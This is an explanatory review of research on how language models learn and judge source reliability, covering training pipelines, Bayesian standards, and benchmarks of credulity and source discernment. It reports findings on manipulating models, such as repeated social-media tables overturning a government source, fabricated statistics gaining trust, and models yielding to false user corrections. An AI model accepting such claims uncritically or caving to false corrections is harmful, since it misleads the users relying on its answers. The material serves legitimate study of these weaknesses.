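# Training order, source labels and how language models learn which sources to trust

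## What it means for a language model to trust a source

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers train the model by having it predict each token in real documents from the tokens before it, and adjusting its parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. This training, called next-token prediction, does not depend on whether the text is true, so the model also learns to predict false sentences that appear often in the data. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the training is narrow. It trains a model to predict text, which even fairly small models do better than people,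 but does not directly train it to answer questions well.

### The stages of training

Training happens in stages, each with its own data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. It covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and most of the rest from code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and then the models train further on long documents. The word "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data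 than pretraining and for longer than fine-tuning.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own attempts, for instance by checking the result of a calculation. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same pipeline for a Swiss family of open models, but with reinforcement learning before preference optimisation.

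Developers already select and order their training text, but reliability plays little part in either choice. The Olmo team scored web pages for quality, discarded those with low scores and repeated those with high ones. But it had trained the scorer to recognise text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum, so a clearly written page of false claims could score well.

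### Trust in the weights and trust in the prompt

After training, a model's weights hold what it learned from trillions of tokens. The prompt is the text the model is currently processing, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any web page a search tool has fetched. Processing a prompt does not change the weights. When the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. A model can come to trust a source more or less through either its training or the prompt.

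In training, trusting a source means internalising its documents. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, say that a model internalises a document when it treats the content as true in answering related questions. A model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will suggest travelling to Rome when someone asks how to get to the tower. They contrast a Wikipedia article with a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The model has to predict the tokens of both, but it can learn the post as an example of what people write on 4chan and still never draw on it when someone asks about Paris. Their experiments also separated predicting a text from internalising it, since the model fitted statements from a reliable and an unreliable source about equally well but relied on them unequally.

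In a prompt, trust means the weight a model gives to a quoted source. It can be seen in how far the model's answer moves when a user attributes a claim to Wikipedia, or to someone on 4chan. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a named news outlet gives a different figure, and ask again. Their score for source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the shift and an independent rating of the outlet's reliability. They distinguish this from truth discernment, which means moving further when the new figure is closer to the truth than the model's original answer.

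A model's trust in a source during training can differ from its trust in the same source in a prompt. A model might learn nothing from 4chan during training and still accept as true a 4chan post that a user quotes to it, because adjusting weights over many documents is a different process from reading one prompt.

### Credulity and source discernment

Credulity is a model's overall readiness to accept claims, whoever makes them. Source discernment is a model's tendency to update its beliefs more in response to a reliable source than an unreliable one. A change that lowers credulity can easily be mistaken for one that raises discernment. Signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes the two.

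Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, apply it to users who dispute a model's answer. They collect questions that the model consistently gets right and questions that it consistently gets wrong. A simulated user then pushes for a different answer, which is false in the one set and true in the other. H is the rate at which the model accepts sound corrections, F the rate at which it accepts false ones, and from these come two numbers:

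d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates sound corrections from false ones better. The bias c measures the model's general tendency to reject corrections, and ranges from negative for a model that yields easily to positive for one that seldom yields.

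A hypothetical model accepts 93% of sound corrections and 69% of false ones. The z values are about 1.5 and 0.5, so d′ is 1 and c is −1. Its developer adds a stern warning to the prompt, and the rates fall to 50% and 16%. False acceptances have dropped by more than three quarters, but the z values are now 0 and −1, so d′ is still 1 and only c has changed, to 0.5. The model accepts fewer corrections of both kinds, including only half of the sound ones, and is no better at telling sound corrections from false ones.

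Something close to this happens with real models. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. When the user claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama 3.3 70B's acceptance of false corrections from 0.97 to 0.11, and its acceptance of sound ones from 0.99 to 0.38. Llama's d′ did improve under some kinds of pressure, partly because its acceptance rates without the instruction were so close to 1 that they left no difference to measure. With GPT-6 Luna, the instruction raised c under every kind of pressure but did not raise d′. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked models to check the statistics in what they read. The models' trust in valid figures fell along with their trust in impossible ones, though not always by as much.

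Used this way, d′ may not measure trust in the source, because a model can reject a false correction by redoing the sum, regardless of who made the correction. Pradhan and Goley draw on work about how people guard against being misled to distinguish source-level vigilance, which is attention to the speaker, from content-level vigilance, which is attention to whether the message is coherent. To isolate the effect of the source, an experimenter has to hold the claim fixed and vary who makes it. H then becomes the acceptance rate for reliable sources and F the rate for unreliable ones, and the same two formulas apply.

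### How far belief should move

Discernment needs a standard because a model could respond to a source's reliability but do so far too much or too little. Bayes' rule provides that standard. For a question with two possible answers, a model's "belief" is the probability it gives to its own answer. For a model that reasons before it answers, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, estimate that probability by asking the same question up to 500 times and counting how often the model gives each answer.

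Now a source of reliability r, meaning that it is right with probability r, contradicts the model. If the model's answer is true, the source had a chance of 1 − r of contradicting it. If the model's answer is false, the chance was r. So the odds on the model's answer should change by the ratio of the two:

new odds = prior odds × (1 − r) / r

With 80% confidence beforehand the prior odds are 4 to 1, and the rule gives these results:

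| Reliability of the source (r) | Odds after the contradiction | Belief in the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 94% |

A source with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than chance and should not change the model's confidence. If a source that is usually wrong contradicts the model, the model should become more confident in its answer. The model should switch answers only if r is greater than its prior confidence, a rule that *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) builds into its tests. The reliability needed to change an answer therefore depends on how confident the model is in it. A source at 0.75 should overturn an answer held at 70% confidence but not one held at 80%. In the table, a credulous model shows large drops in every row, while a discerning model shows drops that differ widely between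 rows.

The accuracy at which a source becomes useless depends on the number of possible answers. For four-choice questions, where a wrong source picks evenly among the wrong answers, Guo and colleagues derive a shift of log(3r / (1 − r)) in the log-odds of the answer the source suggests, where r is the probability that the source is right. The shift is zero at r = 0.25, so a source that is right 25% of the time is useless. A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on its suggestion by 4.5 with four choices, but by 1.5 with two. Small models do not follow this formula, and move towards a source's suggestion even when the prompt describes the source as useless.

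The rule makes two assumptions that real sources can violate. It assumes that the source is independent of what the model already knows, but a web page that copied its facts from the model's training data adds no new evidence. It also gives the source a single value of r, although an outlet may be reliable on election results and unreliable on nutrition. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, focuses on this second problem. It credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with distinguishing two kinds of failure: a model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly but not use that judgement. Better information about sources would help with the first but might not help with the second.

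### Why labels and order might matter

The case for expecting labels or data order to affect any of this runs through four premises.

1. Text carries detectable marks of its source.
2. Training rewards a model for learning which marks go with text that helps predict other text.
3. What the model learns about those marks changes how far it internalises later text that carries them.
4. The habit carries over to sources quoted in a prompt.

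There is plenty of evidence that text carries detectable marks of its source. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small classifier to sort passages from six sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and a scientific paper archive, and it got 98.25% right. People find that task easy too. On a harder task, distinguishing C4 from FineWeb, two collections filtered from the same web archive by similar methods, the classifier reached 88% and two machine-learning researchers reached 63%. With the formatting removed, the classifier still reached about 72%. But knowing that a passage comes from C4 is little help in deciding whether to believe it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose a closer link between features of text and reliability.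 They suggest that truthful writers share some features, untruthful writers share others, and a model learns to represent the two groups.

Learning to predict text can teach a model to use such marks for two reasons. First, Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the text, and that these inferences then shape what it writes. Second, some sources help a model predict other documents more than others do. A Wikipedia article on Marie Curie makes textbooks, quizzes and obituaries easier to predict, while an invented biography on 4chan helps with little beyond its own thread. However, text can help a model predict other text without being true. A conspiracy theory repeated on a thousand sites helps a model predict all thousand, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such widespread falsehoods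 could distort what a model learns about reliability.

The effect on later learning is the least obvious step. A model learns that Wikipedia is useful from documents it has already seen. The premise requires this to change how the model learns from new documents, so that a text labeled as Wikipedia changes its later answers more than the same text labeled as 4chan. The training objective does not explicitly require this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have produced the effect in small artificial datasets. They call it implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training changes how strongly a model learns from later documents, without any procedure designed to do so.

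Trust in a source that a model learns during training may or may not carry over to prompts. If the model has learned to treat a source label as meaning roughly "what follows is true", it might do so wherever the label appears. But a web address at the head of a training document and the words "according to Wikipedia" in a user's message are different strings, and the model may never connect them. Post-training can also teach habits of agreement that have nothing to do with sources.

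Labels are relevant to the premise about marks because they make otherwise faint marks clear and uniform. Order matters to the premise about later learning, since a model that sees evidence about its sources early has more text left to apply it to. If what the model learns about sources in training does not carry over to its prompt, labels might still keep falsehoods out of the weights but leave the model just as likely to believe a page pasted into the prompt. Even if all four premises hold, the model could become less credulous, more discerning, or both, and testing it only on bad sources would not distinguish these outcomes.

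## How well current models weigh sources in a prompt

Knowing how well models weigh sources now helps in judging whether labels or data order could improve them. The tests in this section measure how much models trust sources in a prompt, which is the last step in a process that begins with training data. Most of the tests provide little evidence about the training that produced the result.

### Reliable and unreliable news outlets

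Learn2Discern, a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, asks a model a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973, before and after showing it a figure attributed to a news outlet. The researchers create this figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The model's first answer is its prior, its second is its posterior, and the distance between them is the size of the update.

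The 4,248 questions come from trivia collections, real search queries, the US General Social Survey and World Bank statistics. The 132 outlets fall into six groups of 22, covering three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores combine several published rating systems, which are broadly consistent. Reliable and unreliable outlets get the same mixture of true and false figures, so a model can tell them apart only by what it has already learned about them. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, 93% agreed that a model should update more in response to the more reliable source.

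Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, an outlet's reliability made almost no difference to how far it moved the models. The rank correlation between reliability and the size of the update ranged from 0.019 for Qwen2.5 14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. In pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion, the more reliable outlet moved each model further only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Popularity had about twice the correlation that reliability had (0.07 versus 0.03), though both are tiny. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

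These numbers may somewhat understate how well the models weigh sources. The correlation compares raw updates across questions in different units, so a slight revision to a large quantity ranks above a complete revision to a percentage, regardless of the source. The paired measure avoids that problem but counts a tie as half, which is what a model gets if it ignores both outlets. But neither flaw would hide a strong preference for reliable outlets.

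Another possible explanation is that a user who reports what an outlet said is passing on hearsay, and a model might reasonably discount all hearsay equally. To test this, the researchers reran some trials with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, either telling the models that a web search had verified the outlet's statement or presenting the statement as a search result. Neither wording significantly changed source discernment.

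Newer models got better at truth discernment, which means changing their answer more when the outlet's figure is closer to the truth than their own. GPT-4o scored 0.08 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 0.22. GPT-5 also kept its answer 92% of the time when it was right and the outlet was wrong, up from 87%. But source discernment fell from 0.06 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for GPT-5.

The results on model size are mixed, though the paper summarizes them as showing that larger models improve on truth and not on sources. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had significantly higher source discernment than their "mini" versions, and GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o mini. But GPT-5 did not beat GPT-5 mini, and the larger Qwen model did not beat the smaller one. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, whereas judging an outlet takes knowledge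 of that outlet, which training may not supply.

Even truth discernment was poor on average. Models with a wrong first answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials versus 21.3%). They used outside claims best on the datasets where they already knew the most, so users had the least need for those claims there.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

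Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer. This tested whether the models misjudged the outlets or judged them accurately but didn't use those judgments in their answers. The ratings were moderately accurate, correlating 0.41 with the published scores. With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089. When the researchers used the models' own ratings instead of the published scores, source discernment was 0.46.

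Once a model has written down a rating, it acts on that rating to a fair degree. But some of the 0.46 may be an artefact. The model sees the outlet's figure before it rates the outlet, so it could give the outlet a lower rating because the figure looks wrong.

Asking models to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but also made them change their answers so readily that they abandoned more correct ones. Asking them first to check whether their original answer was right helped them keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth.

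Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), found a similar gap between knowledge and use with whole documents. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times down to fan fiction and unattributed conspiratorial rambling. They gave each document a matching web address, placed it among irrelevant web pages, and warned the model being tested, in the prompt, to disregard untrustworthy sources.

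In the first task, the only document that answers the question is a bad one, and the model should reply "I don't know". GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 repeated the bad document's answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37% of the time for 4chan, 47% for unattributed text and 71% for fan fiction.

The second task adds a reliable document that gives a slightly different figure. Now o3 failed to give the reliable figure in only 1% to 8% of cases for every pairing but one, and GPT-4o in 10% to 34%. The third task asks for a factual summary based on a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a fact the other lacks. The unreliable document influenced between 41% and 87% of o3's summaries. It influenced 5% to 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, except when the unreliable source was Reddit, which influenced around 60%.

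In the first task, o3 repeats claims from 4chan when that is its only source, even though in the second task it nearly always prefers Britannica when it has both. So a model can rank sources and still trust a bad one when it has no other source to compare it with. A web search that returns one bad page resembles the first task. However, that task has no matching condition with a good source, so it measures only credulity, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score.

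The models' explanations show the same gap. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to treat a fan fiction page with caution, then named the page's invented grant programme in its summary. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair. Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, and when asked to elaborate, it typically added that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

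GPT-4o's error rate was 29% on these real articles, against an average of 20% on the synthetic documents. Style may account for the difference, since two news articles read more alike than an imitation 4chan post and an encyclopaedia entry do. If so, the synthetic results partly measure sensitivity to style and overstate how much the models use the source label. Reasoning models generally did better than others when two documents contradicted each other, but o3 did no better than GPT-4o on the other two tasks. Within the Gemma and Llama families, larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones.

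### Institutions, individuals and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) removed style altogether by giving 13 open models two plain tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in a single value, such as a date of birth, and named different sources. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose one of the two values.

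The researchers measure the preference for a source as a change in probability:

preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

The study averages the models' preferences over 7,440 conflicts and shows every pair of tables in both orders, because models also favour answers in certain positions. The models consistently preferred government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

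This is compatible with the near-zero scores on Learn2Discern because the tasks differ in two ways. The name "Civil Registry" shows what type of source it is, whereas judging whether a newspaper is reliable requires knowledge of the paper. The facts are also invented, so the model has no prior answer that could conflict with the sources. The two studies have consistent results on popularity, since all 13 models favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

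The preference for institutions turned out to be easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference | Which source the models favour |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
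| Two users, named together above one table | 6 points | Government |

A claim should gain weight when a second independent source supports it, not when the same statement is repeated, but the models did roughly the opposite. Naming a second user above the same table had little effect, while showing one user's table twice was enough to reverse the preference for the government source. Anyone who can get the same false text into several search results could exploit this.

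Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better in the one small model the researchers tried it on. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. A reasoning model might detect that two tables are identical.

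### Fabricated statistics

A source can also win trust by sounding rigorous. Pradhan and Goley show models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a company will keep. They vary only how one source, an analyst, supports an estimate. The analyst gives no support, a sound method with valid statistics, the same method with impossible statistics, or technical jargon that does not fit the question. In one version with impossible statistics, a study of 2,400 customers yields a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, which would require a sample in the millions.

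The analyst's influence is (ŷ − c) / (a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. It is 0 if the model's estimate equals that average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. In one example, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the analyst's interval "seems unrealistically precise for retention data", but still settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.8 to 0.9.

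The averages are less extreme but show the same pattern. When the analyst had no allies, impossible statistics had an influence of 0.67 on Claude Opus 4.5, and valid ones had 0.68. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.48 and 0.58. Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Ill-fitting jargon added almost nothing. The models therefore distinguish competent-sounding analysis from nonsense, but hardly check whether the numbers are possible.

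The models can often do the check when asked. When given only the analyst's claim and told to review its statistics, every model spotted the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. But results varied by subject. Every model missed an impossible p-value in a marketing example in at least 77% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 usually missed an implausible correlation in a public health example that the other models usually caught. The models also criticised every valid claim, so a review counts as detection only if it names the specific flaw. The comparison also changes both the task and the number of claims, since the model reviews one claim in the first setting and combines four in the second.

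Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts did not close this gap, because trust in valid statistics fell too. But trust in impossible statistics sometimes fell much more. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for cut the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and of valid ones by only 0.04. For Opus 4.5, a general instruction to verify statistics produced similar cuts of 0.24 and 0.05. In three weaker models, the checklist raised trust in valid statistics, and in two of those it also raised trust in impossible ones.

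The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models with 32 billion parameters. When a claim stood alone, a classifier trained on one subject could separate valid from impossible statistics in another, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on average, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source chat the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, so this method could no longer reliably detect information about validity when the task required it.

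They suggest that the training data is the cause. Published statistics are nearly always internally consistent, so predicting text rewards a model for recognising the style of good analysis and almost never for checking the arithmetic. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, cleaner training data could make the problem worse.

### Sources with a stated accuracy

In the studies so far, a model has to know or infer how reliable a source is. Guo and colleagues removed that difficulty by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, four-choice questions with a predictor's answer as a hint, and varied the predictor's stated accuracy from 0% to 100%.

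Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance, or 0%, which rules that answer out. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds on the suggested answer by about 360. It multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

The models could lower the odds on an option, and did so sharply when a professor said it was *not* the answer. But a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds on the suggested answer by about half. A hint from the user's dog multiplied them by at least 7, about as much as one from a friend. When hints appeared in a mock search result with a warning not to trust it, they still raised the odds, but by less.

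What these models lack is mainly a way to turn a low number, or a warning, into disbelief. However, they have only a few billion parameters, because the method needs hundreds of sampled answers per question. Larger models differ a great deal from one another, as Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found. They put 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages to four models, first without a hint and then with a sentence attributing one fixed wrong option to some source. They count how often a model that first answered correctly switches to that option. The rates for a source that "is correct N% of the time" were:

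| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responds strongly to a source's stated accuracy, and Claude does so at the top of the range. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 treat a source with a stated accuracy of 20% almost the same as one at 90%, although Qwen3 is more credulous and switches about three times as often as GPT-5.4.

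By the Bayesian standard, GPT-5.4's switching rates are probably too low on the right-hand side of the table, so they may not be the best result. Many of these questions have ten options, in which case a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds on its answer by 9 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 81. A model that accepts this accuracy should switch unless it considered the suggested option at least 81 times less likely than its own. The four models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without a hint, so such confidence would often have been unjustified. By this standard, even Gemma may switch too rarely at 90%. However, a model may discount the stated accuracy, and Ravikiran and Vohra avoid calling all deference irrational.

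All four models switched answers more often when the source was described as "a subject expert" than when it had a stated accuracy of 90%. With the expert, the rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma, although the prompt gave no evidence that the expert existed. Overall, the models switched away from 41% of their correct answers for the expert and 12.5% for "most people who saw this question". The lowest rates in the study are hard to interpret because the researchers did not report how often models switch to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could.

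### Results for newer models

Many of these results come from models that are no longer current. The newest model tested on Learn2Discern was GPT-5, the SMeL Test used models from 2025 and earlier, and the reversal by repetition was found in open models of about the same age. Basta and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, alongside five others. In their study, the source is the user who disputes the model's answer.

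The two GPT-6 models did far better than the rest, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. With no bias either way, a d′ of 1.6 means accepting about 79% of sound corrections and 21% of false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9 and had a negative bias c, so they readily accepted corrections whether or not the user was right. Llama 3.3 70B accepted at least 96% of each kind of correction.

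The most relevant condition for trust in sources is the one where the user cites a textbook without quoting it. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented by the researchers when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real textbooks could have used the citation to improve its discernment. But compared with plain disagreement, citations lowered d′ in four of the seven models. They also made five models readier to give way, including both GPT-6 models, whose d′ showed no reliable change.

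So the newest models' advantage probably comes largely from working the question out again, which is closer to truth discernment than to source discernment. This would fit the trend on Learn2Discern, where newer models improved at judging truth but not at judging sources. A high d′ under pressure from users does not show that GPT-6 Luna would beat GPT-5 at telling reliable newspapers from unreliable ones.

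In a second experiment, several models weighed sources almost perfectly. Seven models acted as customer-support agents under a policy that allowed account changes only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of them never made the change without that confirmation, whatever the user claimed. One of the five was Llama, although it gave way on nearly every factual question. The policy specified which source to trust, so the models did not have to judge how reliable each one was.

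### Where the preferences come from

Any preference models have for some sources must come from training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, show that models have preferences based on the names of sources. They gave twelve mostly small models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

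Swapping the outlet names on real articles about 3,855 news events noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect. Some of the preferences were sensible. The models chose a medical paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, but a computer vision paper with the same label 19% of the time. Others depended on how the source was named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name and in 53% under its social media handle.

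Khan and colleagues searched ten large pretraining collections for documents containing both a news outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the outlets. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less but ranked high. This is evidence against the simple hypothesis that a model rates an outlet highly because its training text often mentions the outlet alongside words of praise.

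This result rules out only a crude version of the hypothesis. A document can mention an outlet and journalistic standards to complain that the outlet has none, yet the complaint is still counted as praise. The search also covered only one phrase, and these models may not have been trained on the collections searched. A better test would sort the mentions into favourable and unfavourable, or change the mentions and retrain a model.

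Post-training also seems to matter. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 started from the same pretrained model but have markedly different preferences. Yet the agreement among models from different companies suggests a common origin, and Khan and colleagues point to the web text that the companies share. A model may learn sources' reputations in pretraining, and post-training may then affect how much it acts on them.

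Ahdritz and Kleiman put more weight on gaps in pretraining. Developers usually train models on documents in no particular order and with no record of where each came from, so a model has to distinguish sources mostly by style. Documents on the same subject also seldom appear together, so the model gets little training in detecting disagreements between them. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest one possible remedy, which is to attach information such as web addresses to each document during pretraining, but they did not try it.

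## Learning which sources are reliable from agreement in the data

Without source labels, a model can learn which sources are reliable during pretraining only from how well the documents agree with each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small dataset to test whether a model detects that one source's statements agree with other documents and another's do not, and whether it then learns more from new statements that carry the more reliable source's mark. Only the second result would count as implicit meta-learning, since a model could sort old statements into right and wrong without changing how it learns from new ones.

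### One alias, two stages of training

The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a database and replaced each name with a random string, which they shorten to three letters in their examples. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They gave dates only by decade or century, because an exact birthday would identify the person almost as well as a name.

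A "definition" links an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is one of two tags, each a random string like the alias, and represents a source. In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and question-answer pairs. Each was a separate document, so the model never saw a definition next to a question about the same alias.

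Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never do. For example, if xyz is defined as Cleopatra with the reliable tag, the answers describe xyz as a queen who lived in Egypt in the 1st century BC. If abc is defined as Socrates with the unreliable tag, the answers describe a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. Each tag is used for 1,000 aliases, and each alias has five question-answer pairs that confirm or contradict its definition.

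The second stage contained only definitions, all of new people. For example, a definition with the reliable tag identified the alias bgn as Charles Darwin. This stage included no questions about bgn, so nothing confirmed the definition and the model gained nothing in training by believing it. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model what bgn did. The answer "scientist" would suggest that the model had internalised the definition, while "king" would suggest a guess based on the royalty in the data. They asked the same question about qwe, which a definition with the unreliable tag identified as Marie Curie. Both definitions matched the answers scored as correct in the test.

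The model answered more questions correctly about aliases like bgn than about aliases like qwe. Each of the 20 runs used new tags and aliases and a new random division of the people, so only the tag's record in the first stage can explain the difference, not Darwin's fame or the spelling of a tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

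The model was not very selective even in the first stage. Compared with having no definition for an alias, correct definitions improved its answers to unseen questions and false definitions made them slightly worse. So it had partly absorbed statements that the rest of its training data contradicted. The first version of *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) concluded that usefulness for predicting other data cannot be the only reason a model internalises a statement. The later version suggests that seeing an alias and a name side by side may be enough for a model to associate them. An unreliable tag weakens that association but does not remove it.

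In this experiment, a "reliable" source is one that agrees with the question-answer pairs, which are only more text. If the researchers had made the answers false and changed nothing else, the model would have learned to favour the tag that agreed with the false answers.

### Sources that are right most of the time

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers varied how well the tags predicted the truth. They made a fraction α of the reliable tag's definitions correct and the same fraction of the unreliable tag's definitions false. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them, internalising a definition according to whether the answers supported it. As α rose, the model treated the two tags more differently.

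At α = 0.95, the model internalised false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad tag, even though five question-answer pairs contradicted each false definition and five supported each true one.

By Bayes' rule, this is too much trust. If a source is right 95% of the time, the odds that its definition is true are 19 to 1. Suppose each conflicting answer is only four times as likely if the definition is false as if it is true. Five independent conflicting answers then multiply the odds against the definition by 1,024, making it about 54 times as likely to be false as true. The test makes the model look a little worse than it is, because it asks for the name behind an alias and only the definition supplies a name, so the model has no other name to give. Still, the result suggests that a model could learn an occasional falsehood from a source with a good record,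 even when other training documents contradict that falsehood.

A result involving a third tag, which first appeared in the second stage, is harder to explain. If the first stage had taught the model to trust the reliable tag, the model should have learned definitions with that tag better than definitions with the new one. On direct questions about names, it instead did better on aliases whose definitions had the new tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

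The first stage may have taught the model mostly distrust, so that it discounted the bad tag and gained little or nothing from the good one. Another possible explanation is interference between old and new definitions. The model had already seen 1,000 people introduced with each familiar tag, 20 times over, so it may have had more trouble keeping new definitions with that tag apart from the old ones. Either way, the gap between the two familiar tags remains, and that gap corresponds to source discernment. But the result counts against concluding from the experiment that a good record makes a model trust a source more. If web addresses worked the same way, a model might learn more readily from a site it had never seen than from one with a long record of accuracy.

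### What strengthens and weakens the effect

The order of the words inside a definition turned out to matter a great deal:

| Order within the definition | Direct questions about the name | Questions about the person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | Effect | Effect |
| Alias, tag, name | Effect | Effect |
| Alias, name, tag | No effect | Weaker effect |
| Name before alias (three orders) | No effect | No clear effect, with one odd exception |

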